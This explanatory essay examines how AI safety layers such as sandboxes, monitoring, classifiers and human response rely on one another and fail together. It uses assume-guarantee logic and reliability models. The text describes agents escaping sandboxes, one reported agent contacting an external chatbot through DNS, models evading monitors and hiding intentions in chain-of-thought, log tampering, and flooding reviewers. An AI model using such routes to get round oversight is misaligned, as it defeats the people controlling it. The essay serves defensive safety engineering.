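# When AI safety layers each assume the others work: reliance between safeguards and the case for certifying them independently

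## Safety layers at an AI developer and what each is meant to do

AI developers use several safeguards against serious harm. They train a model to behave as intended, screen its inputs and outputs, restrict what it can access, monitor what it does, and keep people on call who can shut it off. Each safeguard is called a safety layer and has its own job of preventing, detecting or limiting harm. Developers use several layers because any one will sometimes fail, and another can then catch what it missed. This works badly if the people who run each layer rely on the others.

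Suppose a company trains AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions, such as writing and running code. A monitoring team reads transcripts of what the agents do. Because reading every transcript is expensive and the agents run in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate them from other systems, the team reads only one in fifty. The sandbox team knows that an ingenious agent could reach the internet through a shared service for downloading software. Closing this route would delay research for weeks, and the team expects monitoring to catch any agent that uses it, so they leave it open. Both decisions are defensible, but together they leave a route out of the sandbox while forty-nine in fifty of the transcripts that could show an agent using it go unread.

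### From the model to the people on call

One of those agents might be partway through a programming task that it could finish sooner by breaking into another company's server. Up to seven layers are meant to prevent the break-in. Companies divide the work differently, so this section names the usual owner of each layer.

Alignment training acts before there is any command to block. Research teams reward some behaviour and penalise other behaviour so that the model does not attempt the break-in. Much of the difficulty lies in not rewarding the wrong thing. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 describe a first line of defence as stopping training from reinforcing "reward hacks", the tricks by which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Removing the dangerous skill altogether would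 be better still, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's statement of its safety strategy, describes this as technically elusive so far.

The next layer is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer, or a business building on the model, places before the user's text. Examples are "stay inside this folder" and "do not contact outside machines." Product teams usually write the system prompt. It works only to the extent that training has made the model follow instructions.

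Classifiers are separate models that label inputs or outputs as dangerous so that other software can block them. A safeguards or trust-and-safety team normally builds and tunes them. A related check can sit between an agent and its tools. For example, OpenAI in principle requires employees who use Codex, its programming assistant, to run an "Auto-Review" that judges risky operations and hands them back to the user, according to a Japanese news report on the company's latest safety policy, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

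Access limits control who may use a capable model and which files, tools and credentials the model itself may use. Security engineers manage the model's permissions, while product and policy staff vet customers. For the model's permissions, Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security and treat the AI system as an untrusted insider, meaning someone with legitimate access who might be misusing it. OpenAI's Daybreak programme limits customer access by offering stronger cyber capabilities only to defenders the company has vetted.

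If the agent still issues its command, the sandbox should keep that command from affecting anything outside it. Infrastructure and security teams own this layer. 日本時事新聞 describes three nested barriers that OpenAI now has around its research models: a sandbox that limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine that separates the work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the design aims to ensure that compromising one workload or supporting service does not by itself open a path to the internet or to other internal networks.

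Monitoring is meant to detect a model's attempts at misbehavior, whether or not they succeed. Safety researchers and security staff tend to share responsibility for it. In the system that OpenAI described in August 2026, lightweight detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (the word-fragments in which a model produces text) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which are slower and use more computing power. The investigators examine the agent's actions and any reasoning it has written out, a method known as chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models, so a team might prefer to monitor less. Until that summer, the company had concentrated on the runs it judged most dangerous and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. Even monitoring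 every run would not guarantee that every attempt is detected. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model reports that the model could sometimes evade the monitors during sabotage tasks when testers instructed it to.

The last layer is people. Under the August rules, an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An incident on 20 September 2026 gives some idea of how long this takes. According to 日本時事新聞, an agent in training sent questions to an external chatbot through DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours.

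In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central switch for research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that it cuts off a job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, and that it refuses all requests if Control Room itself goes down. It acts where the model produces output, so it works even if a researcher has not written a stop function into an experiment. However, the 35 seconds begin only after a person or a monitoring system decides to intervene. If most of the September delay went into deciding, a faster switch would not have shortened it much.

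People sometimes call a sequence like this a "chain of responsibility", though the phrase has no settled technical meaning in AI safety. In Australia it refers to a body of road transport law, and in software engineering to a design pattern in which a request passes from handler to handler until one of them deals with it. The two teams above closely resemble the software pattern and share its well-known flaw, which is that a request can pass through the whole chain without any handler dealing with it.

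### Layering as stated policy

AI developers describe their safety work in layers. Shah and colleagues set out two lines of defence against misalignment, by which they mean a model knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. The first, work on the model itself, aims to make it aligned. The second, measures around the model such as monitoring and access control, is meant to prevent severe harm even if the model is misaligned. Shah and colleagues also combine both kinds of measure against misuse by people, which they call "defense in depth". They describe their approach as exploratory and expect it to change. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 also included defence in depth among its requirements for models able to give substantial help to weapon-makers, according to *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies.

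OpenAI has redrawn its list several times. In a livestream on 28 October 2025 the company presented five layers, running from the inside of the model outwards:

- value alignment, or what the model fundamentally cares about;
- goal alignment, or how it follows instructions;
- reliability, including whether it expresses uncertainty on hard tasks;
- adversarial robustness, or how it withstands deliberate attack;
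- systemic safety, meaning protections such as security and limits on data and devices, which do not depend on the model's intelligence or alignment.

Four of those five are properties of the model. Only systemic safety would still be standing if the model turned out to be untrustworthy.

In August 2026 OpenAI named "three reinforcing safeguards": monitoring, alignment and security. The September guidelines for training listed "containment" instead of security and kept the other two. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, lists four safeguards: alignment, security and sandboxing, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring with response. This is the company's current account, and for practical purposes it has replaced the five layers of 2025. Only one entry now covers the model's own good behaviour, down from four, and monitoring has its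 own entry, which it lacked in 2025.

The lists describe engineering, while OpenAI's rules about who decides on safeguards remain in a separate policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) still called the foundation of its approach in May. Under this policy, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

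The November policy also ties the layers to the stage a model has reached. 日本時事新聞 sets out the scheme, which looks like this in English:

| Stage | How people use the model | Layers that carry most of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolation | Sandbox, monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' real work, outside the isolated environment | Alignment, classifiers, monitoring |
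| External deployment | Wide release to people and organisations | Alignment, classifiers, investigation after the fact |

During research, OpenAI confines the model because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Before employees start using the model for real work, a safety review tests its alignment and how easily it can be monitored. The model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, which OpenAI describes as a large change in risk. OpenAI therefore loosens confinement based on evidence about other layers. This is reasonable, since a permanently sandboxed model is of little use, but the quality of the alignment tests matters much more once the model leaves isolation.

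OpenAI's wording on how far alignment can be relied on has also varied with context. The OpenAI overview for Astra's release calls alignment the "primary lever" against misbehaviour by the model and monitoring an additional protection. Two days earlier, OpenAI had described detecting and containing misaligned actions as "a second layer of defense". Both phrases treat the model's own dispositions as the first safeguard, which fits a released product but would poorly describe the research stage.

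### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

Defence in depth means using several layers of protection so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Other industries relied on it long before AI developers did. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks for multiple independent and redundant layers at nuclear plants, on the premise that people and machines will fail at some point and that plants should not rely on any single barrier, however robust. For example, if one fire suppression system fails, another should back it up.

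James Reason, of the University of Manchester, proposed the best-known model of the idea, the Swiss cheese model, around 1990. Each defence is a slice of cheese, and the holes are its weaknesses, which keep changing in size and position. Usually a hazard that gets through one slice is stopped by the next. An accident happens when holes in every slice briefly line up and let the hazard through. Reason separated active failures, the unsafe acts that directly cause an accident, from latent ones, which can lie dormant for days or months beforehand. In the example of the two teams, the open route and the thin sampling are both latent failures, which do no harm until an agent finds the route.

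Both ideas work only if the layers' weaknesses do not line up. Each slice can have holes, provided another slice usually stops whatever gets through. Nuclear regulators make this condition explicit in their guidance on changes to a plant, where they ask whether a change would weaken the independence of the barriers or introduce a new common-cause failure, in which one shared cause makes several layers fail.

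Reason's Swiss cheese model can mislead when applied to AI. In the model, holes line up by bad luck, but the sandbox team left a hole open because it relied on the layer behind it, and the monitoring team weakened its layer because it relied on the one in front. A capable agent or a determined attacker can also search for holes, which an ordinary industrial hazard cannot. Critics in safety research have long complained that people apply the model too broadly and with too little support from other models, and for AI the complaint seems right.

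A developer can make it less likely that safety layers fail together by designing one layer on the assumption that another has already failed. Google DeepMind's second line of defence is designed this way. *All the labs AI safety plans* describes a similar practice at Anthropic, which measured the dangerous abilities of model versions without their safety training, on the assumption that an attacker might strip it out, so that the estimate of danger did not depend on alignment training.

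### Tests, audits and certificates

Whether a layer deserves other teams' trust is a factual question, and people often confuse the different ways of answering it.

A test runs the layer and records what happens. OpenAI tests its sandbox by having groups of its strongest models try to break out of it. This is a form of red teaming, in which friendly testers attack a system. The result holds only for the attacks they tried on the version they attacked. To make such results more informative, Shah and colleagues propose giving the attackers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, and keeping them separate from the people who built the defences, so that the two groups do not share blind spots.

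An audit checks records, procedures and other evidence against a set of criteria, and need not involve a new attack. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cites SOC 2 Type II evaluations of the company's security programme, in which an outside accounting firm reports on whether controls operated as described over a period of time. Such an audit can establish that the monitoring team reviewed its alerts on schedule, but not how many dangerous actions raised no alert.

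A certificate is a formal finding that a layer meets a stated requirement under stated assumptions. Certification is independent when the builder does not control the certifier. A certificate normally draws on tests and audits, and adds a definite claim from a named certifier. Other teams can act on that claim without repeating the work, and the certifier can withdraw it. The wording around certificates needs care. For example, the same framework describes OpenAI's security programme as "aligned with" ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, but that phrase alone doesn't establish whether any outside body has certified the programme.

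On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced outside assessments that combine testing with elements of audit. The assessors may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports what each will do. METR will assess alignment and monitoring separately on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment evaluations, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and then whether the existing safeguards would detect this, which is the task closest to the problem of the two teams. Reports are to follow, but none of these tasks, as announced, ends in a finding that a given layer stops a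 stated share of dangerous actions under stated conditions.

OpenAI's internal approvals are not certificates either, because the company grants them to its own researchers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The company calls this an aspiration and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. OpenAI's Control Room already applies part of this idea, since every research job that runs agents must link to an approved safety case, as Raj reports.

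## How one layer comes to rely on another

Claims that a safety layer works are nearly always conditional. A sandbox keeps an agent away from other systems if the computer underneath it behaves as specified. A classifier blocks instructions for making a weapon if they are in a language it was trained on. Both claims have the form "if assumption A holds, the layer delivers guarantee G," where A is a condition outside the layer.

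Some of a layer's assumptions are about the world in general, such as that the power will stay on. Others are about a neighbouring layer. Suppose a filter passes suspicious requests to human reviewers, who can read everything they receive if they get only a few requests a day. The reviewers assume the filter will pass only a few, and the filter's builders promise that it will. The reviewers rely on the filter in the strict sense, because their assumption is part of the filter's guarantee.

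A conditional safety claim can be true without protecting anyone. "If the filter works, the reviewers can cope" remains true when the filter is broken and the reviewers are overwhelmed, because it covers only the times when the filter works. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on safeguards for AI agents, states in logical terms that any violation of the assumption makes the guarantee vacuous. A team can therefore test its layer carefully and report a true result, yet leave its colleagues unprotected as soon as the assumption fails.

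### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Computer scientists worked out rules for combining such claims in the 1980s. They wanted to prove facts about programs that run at the same time and affect one another. Proving everything about a large network at once is rarely practical, and it is easier to prove something about each part and then combine the results. Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, described each process with a pair of statements, modelled on those used for what must be true before and after an ordinary program runs. Two years later Jones, in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*, dealt with programs that share storage and can overwrite each other's data. He called the two halves of the description a rely-condition and a guarantee-condition.

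Jones wrote both down so that programmers could avoid finding wrong assumptions late. Under earlier methods, they proved each finished component correct in isolation and then checked that the proofs did not interfere. A wrong assumption might surface only at that last check, when a lot of work already depended on it. If the programmers state the conditions at the start, each can build to the specification without risking that late discovery. The sandbox and monitoring teams described earlier had no such document and could easily learn of their mistake through an escape.

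*Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) states the general rule for a system whose components each deliver a guarantee under an assumption. The system delivers its overall guarantee if the components' guarantees together imply it and each component's assumption follows from the other components' guarantees and the assumptions about the outside world.

They also warned against confusing an assumption with a constraint. A keyboard's designers may assume that nobody presses two keys at once, but the assumption does not prevent anyone from doing so, and the keyboard may misbehave when someone does. Similarly, the sandbox team assumed that monitoring would catch any agent that used the open route, but this assumption did not lead anyone to read more transcripts.

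The rule is easiest to apply when the layers form a sequence. Bensalem and colleagues illustrate this with a care-home robot run by a language model. A caregiver tells it to visit three rooms before 15:00, bring water if a resident needs it, and not disturb anyone during rest periods. The first layer checks the robot's plan against the instruction and the house rules. The second compares the plan with the current state of the building and blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way. The third controls the robot's movements, limits the force of its arm and stops it if a resident steps into the corridor. Each later layer assumes what the one before it guarantees, and no layer relies on a later one, so the argument is not circular.

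In a line of this kind, the robot is safe only if all three layers hold. Strengthening one layer cannot make up for a gap in another, so the line is not defence in depth. If each layer holds on 99% of occasions, the most anyone can guarantee is that the whole line holds on 97%, because the layers might all fail on different occasions. Reliance between layers can turn defence in depth into such a line without anyone choosing it. If monitoring is adequate only while the sandbox holds, a sandbox failure may be enough to cause harm.

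### Circular reliance

The sandbox team considered the sandbox adequate if monitoring caught escapes, and the monitoring team considered light monitoring adequate if the sandbox held. Let S stand for "no agent does harm outside the sandbox" and M for "monitoring misses no agent that is about to do such harm". The sandbox team claims that if M is true, so is S, because people will stop any agent that monitoring catches. The monitoring team claims that if S is true, so is M, because if no agent does harm outside the sandbox, there is none to miss.

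| S (sandbox) | M (monitoring) | "If M, then S" | "If S, then M" |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | true | false |
| false | true | false | true |
| false | false | true | true |

Both claims are true in the top row, where everything works, and in the bottom row, where everything has failed. Establishing both claims therefore rules out only the two middle rows. It shows that the guarantees either both hold or both fail, but gives no reason to think that they hold. If an agent takes the open route in a transcript that nobody reads, and then does harm, the bottom row applies, and each team can still truthfully say that its claim was correct.

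In *A Logical View of Composition*, Abadi and Plotkin describe the general case, in which each of two processes delivers its guarantee if the other does. They note that concluding from this that both deliver is "not sound in general", but it is sometimes sound. For example, suppose that only the first process can change the number x, and only the second can change the number y. If the first never lowers x as long as y has never fallen, and the second never lowers y as long as x has never fallen, then neither number ever falls.

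The difference lies in timing. Jonsson and Tsay explain the solution in *Assumption/Guarantee Specifications in Linear-Time Temporal Logic* and credit it to Misra and Chandy. Each component must keep its guarantee at the first step, and at every later step provided that its surroundings have respected its assumption up to the step before. By induction, both guarantees then hold for as long as the system runs. Neither component can fail first, because it would have to break its guarantee while its assumption was still intact. Misra, Chandy and Smith (1982), in *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples*, use the same kind of induction, counting the messages sent.

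Each guarantee must therefore hold for one step longer than its assumption. Abadi and Lamport (1995) show in *Conjoining Specifications* why it isn't enough for a guarantee to last only as long as its assumption. If both guarantees fail on the same step, each has lasted as long as the other, so both components have kept this weaker promise even though both guarantees have failed. Anyone who starts from the weaker promise must also show that no single step can break both guarantees. In the example of x and y this is easy, because each process changes only its own number and the two changes count as separate steps.

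Safety layers at an AI company rarely have this separation. When an agent does harm through the open route and nobody is reading its transcript, that one event breaks both teams' guarantees. S and M are nearly the same statement, since each is false exactly when an agent gets out and does harm that nobody prevents. Abadi and Plotkin use two identical guarantees as their example of a case where the circular rule fails. The two teams had made one guarantee, which they mistook for two, and each relied on the other to uphold it.

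The induction also needs a safe starting point. It has none if an agent has already planted a program on an outside server when the teams begin to rely on each other, even if both layers work correctly from then on.

The kind of guarantee also matters. Circular reasoning works for guarantees that something bad never happens, which a component can break only at a definite moment, but not for guarantees that something good will eventually happen. Abadi and Lamport give the example of two programs that only copy each other's number, with both numbers starting at 0. Each program guarantees that its number will always be 0 if the other's always is, and both numbers do stay at 0. Each also guarantees that its number will eventually become 1 if the other's does, since it would copy a 1 if one appeared, but neither number ever changes.

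In incident response, teams often promise to act once another team does, without saying by when. A monitoring team may agree to read all of a job's transcripts once the sandbox team reports something odd, while the sandbox team agrees to investigate once monitoring raises an alert. Neither team breaks its promise if both wait forever. A deadline helps because missing it is a failure at a definite time. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dismissing a serious alert is a deadline of this kind.

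Few AI safety layers will satisfy the formal conditions exactly, but the one-step margin suggests a practical requirement. The sandbox should contain the agent on its own for at least as long as people need to notice that monitoring has failed and stop the work. That may take longer than a team expects. In OpenAI's September incident, the work continued for hours after monitoring detected the agent. With monitoring down, people would probably have taken longer to stop it.

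### Five ways a failure spreads

When one layer relies on another, a failure can pass between them in at least five ways. These need different repairs, so this section treats them separately. Here, the "earlier" layer is the one that a dangerous event reaches first. Failures can also pass from the later layer to the earlier one, as they did when the sandbox team left a route open because monitoring was the next layer.

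A team may build the later layer weaker. Suppose a company trains its model to refuse requests for malicious software, and tests suggest that it nearly always does. The team then picks a small, cheap output classifier because it expects very little malicious code to get that far. When someone finds a prompt that defeats the training, the classifier has to screen everything the model can write. This is the easiest of the five to find, because the decision appears in a budget or a design document, and money can usually fix it.

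Reliance is harder to notice when a team has tested the later layer only on what the earlier one lets through. Suppose a team tests its output classifier on a month of real traffic and finds that it misses 2% of dangerous outputs. An input filter had already removed every request written in code or cipher, so the test included none. The team therefore can't use the 2% figure to predict how the classifier will handle such text if the filter fails. The equations that Bensalem and colleagues use distinguish the chance that a layer holds given that the one before it held from its chance of holding overall. A test on filtered traffic measures the first. To learn how the classifier performs after the filter has failed, the team has to test it on the material that the filter normally removes.

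The later layer may also rely on evidence that the failed layer produced. Chain-of-thought monitoring depends partly on reasoning that the monitored model wrote. If alignment training has failed and the model is hiding its intentions, that reasoning may be part of the concealment. Logs stored inside a sandbox have the same weakness, since an agent that breaks the sandbox may be able to edit them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), a study of how decision-makers could show that they understand a safety case, concludes that attacks on the assurance infrastructure can be a route to harm. Reading a false record more carefully helps little, so the monitor needs evidence that the failed layer cannot reach, such as network records kept on a separate machine.

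Sometimes people switch off a later layer because they trust an earlier one. Testers who want to measure how well a model can hack often have to disable the classifiers that would block the attempt, or they would measure the classifiers instead. They accept the risk because the test runs in a sandbox. This is a good reason, but the sandbox loses its backup during the test. The design documents still show both layers, and the sandbox team may have left a minor hole open because it expected the classifiers to be running. Whoever disables a layer should tell every team that relied on it.

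Finally, the earlier layer may fail without a signal. Suppose an input filter's server crashes and the surrounding software responds by letting every request through, which engineers call failing open. The later layers then receive far more harmful requests, and the people who run them don't know it. A company may have reserve reviewers, but they can't help if nobody knows to call them in. OpenAI's Control Room instead blocks everything when it fails, so a failure is hard to overlook. The care-home robot's layers send status reports upwards so that problems are noticed. When someone has rearranged the furniture in Room 18, the layer that controls movement reports the problem, and the layers above it can revise the plan.

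### The overloaded reviewers

An invented example shows how much less effective a layer can become without getting any worse at its own task. Suppose a service receives 2,000 dangerous requests a day. A filter blocks 1,980 of them and flags the other 20 for human reviewers. The company has enough reviewers to read 20 requests a day, and they recognise 95% of the dangerous requests they read. On a normal day they stop 19 of the 20, so one of the 2,000 gets through.

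One morning the filter's blocking function breaks and it flags all 2,000 requests instead. The reviewers still read 20, which is now 1% of what they receive, and they still stop 19. If the software lets unread requests proceed at the end of the day, 1,981 get through.

The reviewers are as accurate as before. They would score 95% on a test of their judgement on either day, and a manager who relied on that figure would expect them to miss about 100 of the 2,000. The true number is nearly twenty times as high, because the layer's performance depends on how many requests arrive as well as on the reviewers' accuracy per request.

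Hiring a hundred times as many reviewers would solve the problem, but no company will do that to prepare for a rare fault. Holding unread requests until someone has looked at them is cheaper and safer. However, at 20 a day, the reviewers would need 100 days to clear one day's backlog, and customers would press the company to release it long before then. The most useful measure is probably an alarm that pauses the service if flagged requests rise above, say, 40 in a day, so that someone can inspect the filter. This costs very little, and it works because reviewers can easily see the filter's failure, provided somebody has decided beforehand that a long queue means a broken filter.

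### What reliance is not

People easily confuse reliance with common-cause failure. Bensalem and colleagues give the example of layers built on the same language model. An adversarial prompt that fools the model may defeat all of them at once, even if nobody designed them to depend on each other. They add that using different models helps only partly, because leading models learn from much of the same data.

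Repairing one layer shows whether another layer was relying on it or shares its fault. If engineers restore the broken filter and the reviewers can cope again without changing their own work, the reviewers were relying on the filter. If two classifiers share a blind spot and engineers correct only the first, the second still has it. Many real failures will involve both problems. A shared fault may break the filter and weaken the monitor, and the reviewers behind them may then get more cases than they can handle.

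Common causes also affect a line of layers and defence in depth in opposite ways. Bensalem and colleagues point out that when failures tend to coincide, their safety estimates remain valid but become overly pessimistic. This is right for the care-home robot, where any single failure is enough to cause trouble, so failures that coincide spoil fewer days than the same number spread out. It is not reassuring for defence in depth, where coinciding failures let harm through.

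Reliance also differs from division of labour. One classifier might detect requests for help with biological weapons and another requests for help with hacking. If the hacking classifier fails, some hacking requests will get through, which may be very serious, but the biology classifier will catch as many requests as before. Neither team's claim depended on the other's guarantee. A company can check this by disabling one layer in a controlled test and seeing whether the other's miss rate changes on its own job. Even if it doesn't, the company should still not count the two classifiers as defence in depth, because only one of them screens for each danger.

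### When reliance is legitimate

No layer can avoid reliance altogether. As Abadi and Lamport observe in a 1995 paper, no component behaves as intended if its surroundings are hostile enough, and even a simple circuit can go wrong if an input wire carries half the proper voltage. Reliance also saves money that a company can spend on better protection elsewhere. If a company can afford it, it is safer to design one layer as if another had already failed, as Google DeepMind does with its second line of defence. Otherwise, relying on another layer is reasonable if someone has written the reliance down, someone checks that it holds, and the people affected are told immediately when it lapses.

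The two teams would have exposed their mistake by writing down what each assumed and did. The sandbox team would have written, "We assume that monitoring catches any agent that uses this route." The monitoring team would have written, "We read one transcript in fifty." Anyone comparing the two would have seen that reading one transcript in fifty could not be relied on to catch every such agent. Barrett and colleagues point out that established safety standards for industrial electronics, cars and railways (IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and EN 50129) already call for written assumptions of use.

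Written assumptions matter even more when a layer moves to a new setting. Barrett and colleagues considered an invented company, RobotCorp, that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' code. They began with a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its model was unable to scheme (pursue hidden aims of its own) to dangerous effect. Part of that argument assumed oversight that a customer does not acquire with the model, so they had to remove that part and build a separate argument about how RobotCorp would oversee the code. The exercise exposed a real gap, although a fictional example cannot show how often real customers overlook it. Barrett and colleagues add that frontier developers do not currently provide safety cases that customers can build into their own.

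Checking a layer's guarantee is harder than writing it down. Someone must confirm that the earlier layer delivers its guarantee at the strength the later one depends on, and must do so again whenever either layer changes. Bensalem and colleagues accept that replacing the underlying model means estimating every layer's reliability afresh. These estimates are difficult because each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it, so an engineer cannot apply the usual statistics for independent trials. Their scheme covers only safeguards outside the model and leaves out alignment training. That is a large omission, since alignment training is the layer a developer relies on most heavily once a model leaves isolation, and its guarantee is the hardest to state. For example, nobody yet knows how to give a trustworthy probability that a model will not attempt a break-in across all the situations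 an agent will meet.

The check should also account for attempts to make the assumption false. An assume-guarantee proof covers every behaviour of the surroundings that satisfies the assumption, including hostile behaviour, whereas a test covers only the attacks somebody tried. An attacker who cannot defeat the layer will therefore target its assumption. If reviewers can read only 20 requests a day, the attacker may hide a dangerous request among 2,000 harmless ones that look suspicious, without needing to break the filter.

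Reporting a lapse is difficult because most assumptions weaken gradually. Bensalem and colleagues propose "robust contracts", under which a small violation of an assumption would cause at most a proportionate loss in the guarantee. They acknowledge that applying this to language models would require a measure of how far apart two behaviours are in meaning, which does not yet exist. The example of the invented reviewers shows why the idea is attractive and how far ordinary arrangements are from it. If the filter flags 3% of dangerous requests instead of 1%, the reviewers receive 60 a day and can read only 20, leaving two-thirds unread. In a case like this, the reviewers need to be told when the daily count first passes 20, because a report made only after the filter has failed completely would come far too late.

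## How much protection is lost when layers fail together

Safety layers can all miss the same dangerous events even if a company has written down and checked every assumption they rely on. The company's protection depends on the joint miss rate, the share of dangerous events that every layer lets through. Teams normally measure their own layer's miss rate, but the joint rate cannot be calculated from those figures alone.

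For three layers, the chain rule of probability gives:

P(all miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first missed) × P(third misses | first and second missed)

The upright bar means "given that", so the second factor is the second layer's miss rate on the events that got past the first. This may be far higher than its miss rate on all events. One reason is that the second layer may rely on the first. The overloaded reviewers normally missed 5% of dangerous requests, but they missed 99% once the filter had failed. Events that are hard for every layer can also raise the second factor, even if no layer relies on another.

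Layers fail independently, in the statistical sense, if a miss by one doesn't change the others' chances of missing the same event. A company can multiply the individual miss rates only if this holds. Three independent layers that each miss 5% of dangerous events would together miss 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125%. If the layers tend to miss the same events, the joint miss rate can be as high as that of the best single layer, here 5%. It can't be higher, because an event that gets past all the layers has to get past that one. Out of a million dangerous events, the three layers would let 125 through if they were independent and 50,000 in the worst case, and measuring each layer separately would give 5% in both cases.

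Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together with probability 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, that probability is 0.1, and a single technique that fails with probability 0.01 would be a tenth as likely to fail as all ten combined. For this reason, Dung and Mai compare alignment techniques by the conditions in which each might fail.

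### A few hard events

Layers can lose most of their joint protection even when their failures are far from perfectly correlated. Suppose that 4% of dangerous events are hard to detect, perhaps because they spread the harm over many innocent-looking steps. Each of three layers misses 80% of these hard events and 1.875% of the rest. Each layer's overall miss rate is 0.04 × 80% + 0.96 × 1.875%, which is 5% as before, so a team that looks only at this figure will notice nothing unusual.

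Of a million dangerous events, 40,000 are hard to catch. The first layer misses 32,000 of these, the second misses 25,600 of those, and the third misses 20,480. Only about six of the 960,000 easier events get past all three. Together, the layers therefore miss about 2.05% of dangerous events, roughly 164 times the rate if the layers failed independently.

The layers in this example do not influence one another, and their failures are independent within the hard events and within the easier ones. But a miss is evidence that the event was hard. Hard events make up 4% of all events, but 64% of those the first layer misses and nearly 99% of those the first two both miss. The second layer therefore misses 52% of the events that got past the first, and the third misses 79% of those that got past both. Multiplying the first layer's 5% miss rate by 52% and 79% gives 2.05% again.

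More layers of the same kind would help little. A fourth would reduce the joint miss rate only to 1.64%, because it too would miss four in five of the hard events. The company would need 26 such layers in total to match three independent ones.

A team would gain more protection by improving one layer on the hard events. Suppose it can cut that layer's miss rate from 5% to 3.2% in either of two ways. Eliminating every miss on the easier events would leave the joint miss rate at about 2.05%, while reducing the miss rate on hard events from 80% to 35% would lower the joint rate to 0.90%. A manager who compared the two projects by the layer's own miss rate would rate them equally.

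### The beta factor

Engineers have had to estimate this loss for decades, particularly in nuclear power, and their simplest method is the beta-factor model. It treats a fraction of each component's failures, called beta, as coming from a shared cause and the rest as independent. According to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a reliability software manual, the model assumes that when the shared cause occurs, every component in the group fails.

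Suppose one tenth of each layer's failures are shared, so beta is 0.1. Each layer's 5% miss rate then consists of 0.5% from the shared cause and 4.5% from independent failures. All three layers miss an event if the shared cause occurs or if three independent failures coincide. The joint miss rate is about 0.5% + (4.5%)³, or 0.51%.

| How the three 5% layers fail | Joint miss rate | Events missed in a million |
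|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.0125% | 125 |
| One tenth of failures shared | 0.51% | about 5,090 |
| 4% of events hard for every layer | 2.05% | about 20,490 |
| Always together | 5% | 50,000 |

Nearly all of the 0.51% comes from the shared cause, and adding layers does not reduce that part. The model is useful mainly because it makes this floor obvious, but it does not supply a value for beta. Beta would have to be about 41% to reproduce the example with hard events, so a company that assumed 10% would underestimate the joint miss rate fourfold.

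Nuclear engineers can estimate such parameters from records of equipment failures. Risk assessments for commercial nuclear plants now mostly use the alpha-factor and multiple-Greek-letter models, according to *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Unlike the beta-factor model, these can represent a cause that disables only some of the components, such as two out of four. There seems to be no comparable public record of failures in AI safety layers, so any beta that a developer chose today would be largely a guess.

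These methods are awkward to apply to software because it doesn't wear out, and copies of a program share every mistake in it. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, adapt the model to software in digital control systems. They distinguish the shared cause of a failure from the coupling mechanism that connects the components to it. For example, if two teams train classifiers on the same mislabelled examples and both classifiers are weaker as a result, the bad labels are the cause and the shared training data is the coupling mechanism. A company that can't find every bad label can still reduce the coupling by giving the teams different data.

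### Twenty-seven programs for one task

A natural way to make layers more independent is to have different people build each one. Software engineers tried this in the 1970s and 1980s with a method called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program without consulting one another, all the versions run at once, and the system acts on the majority answer. The calculations behind the method often assumed that versions written independently would fail independently.

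Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared their output with that of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

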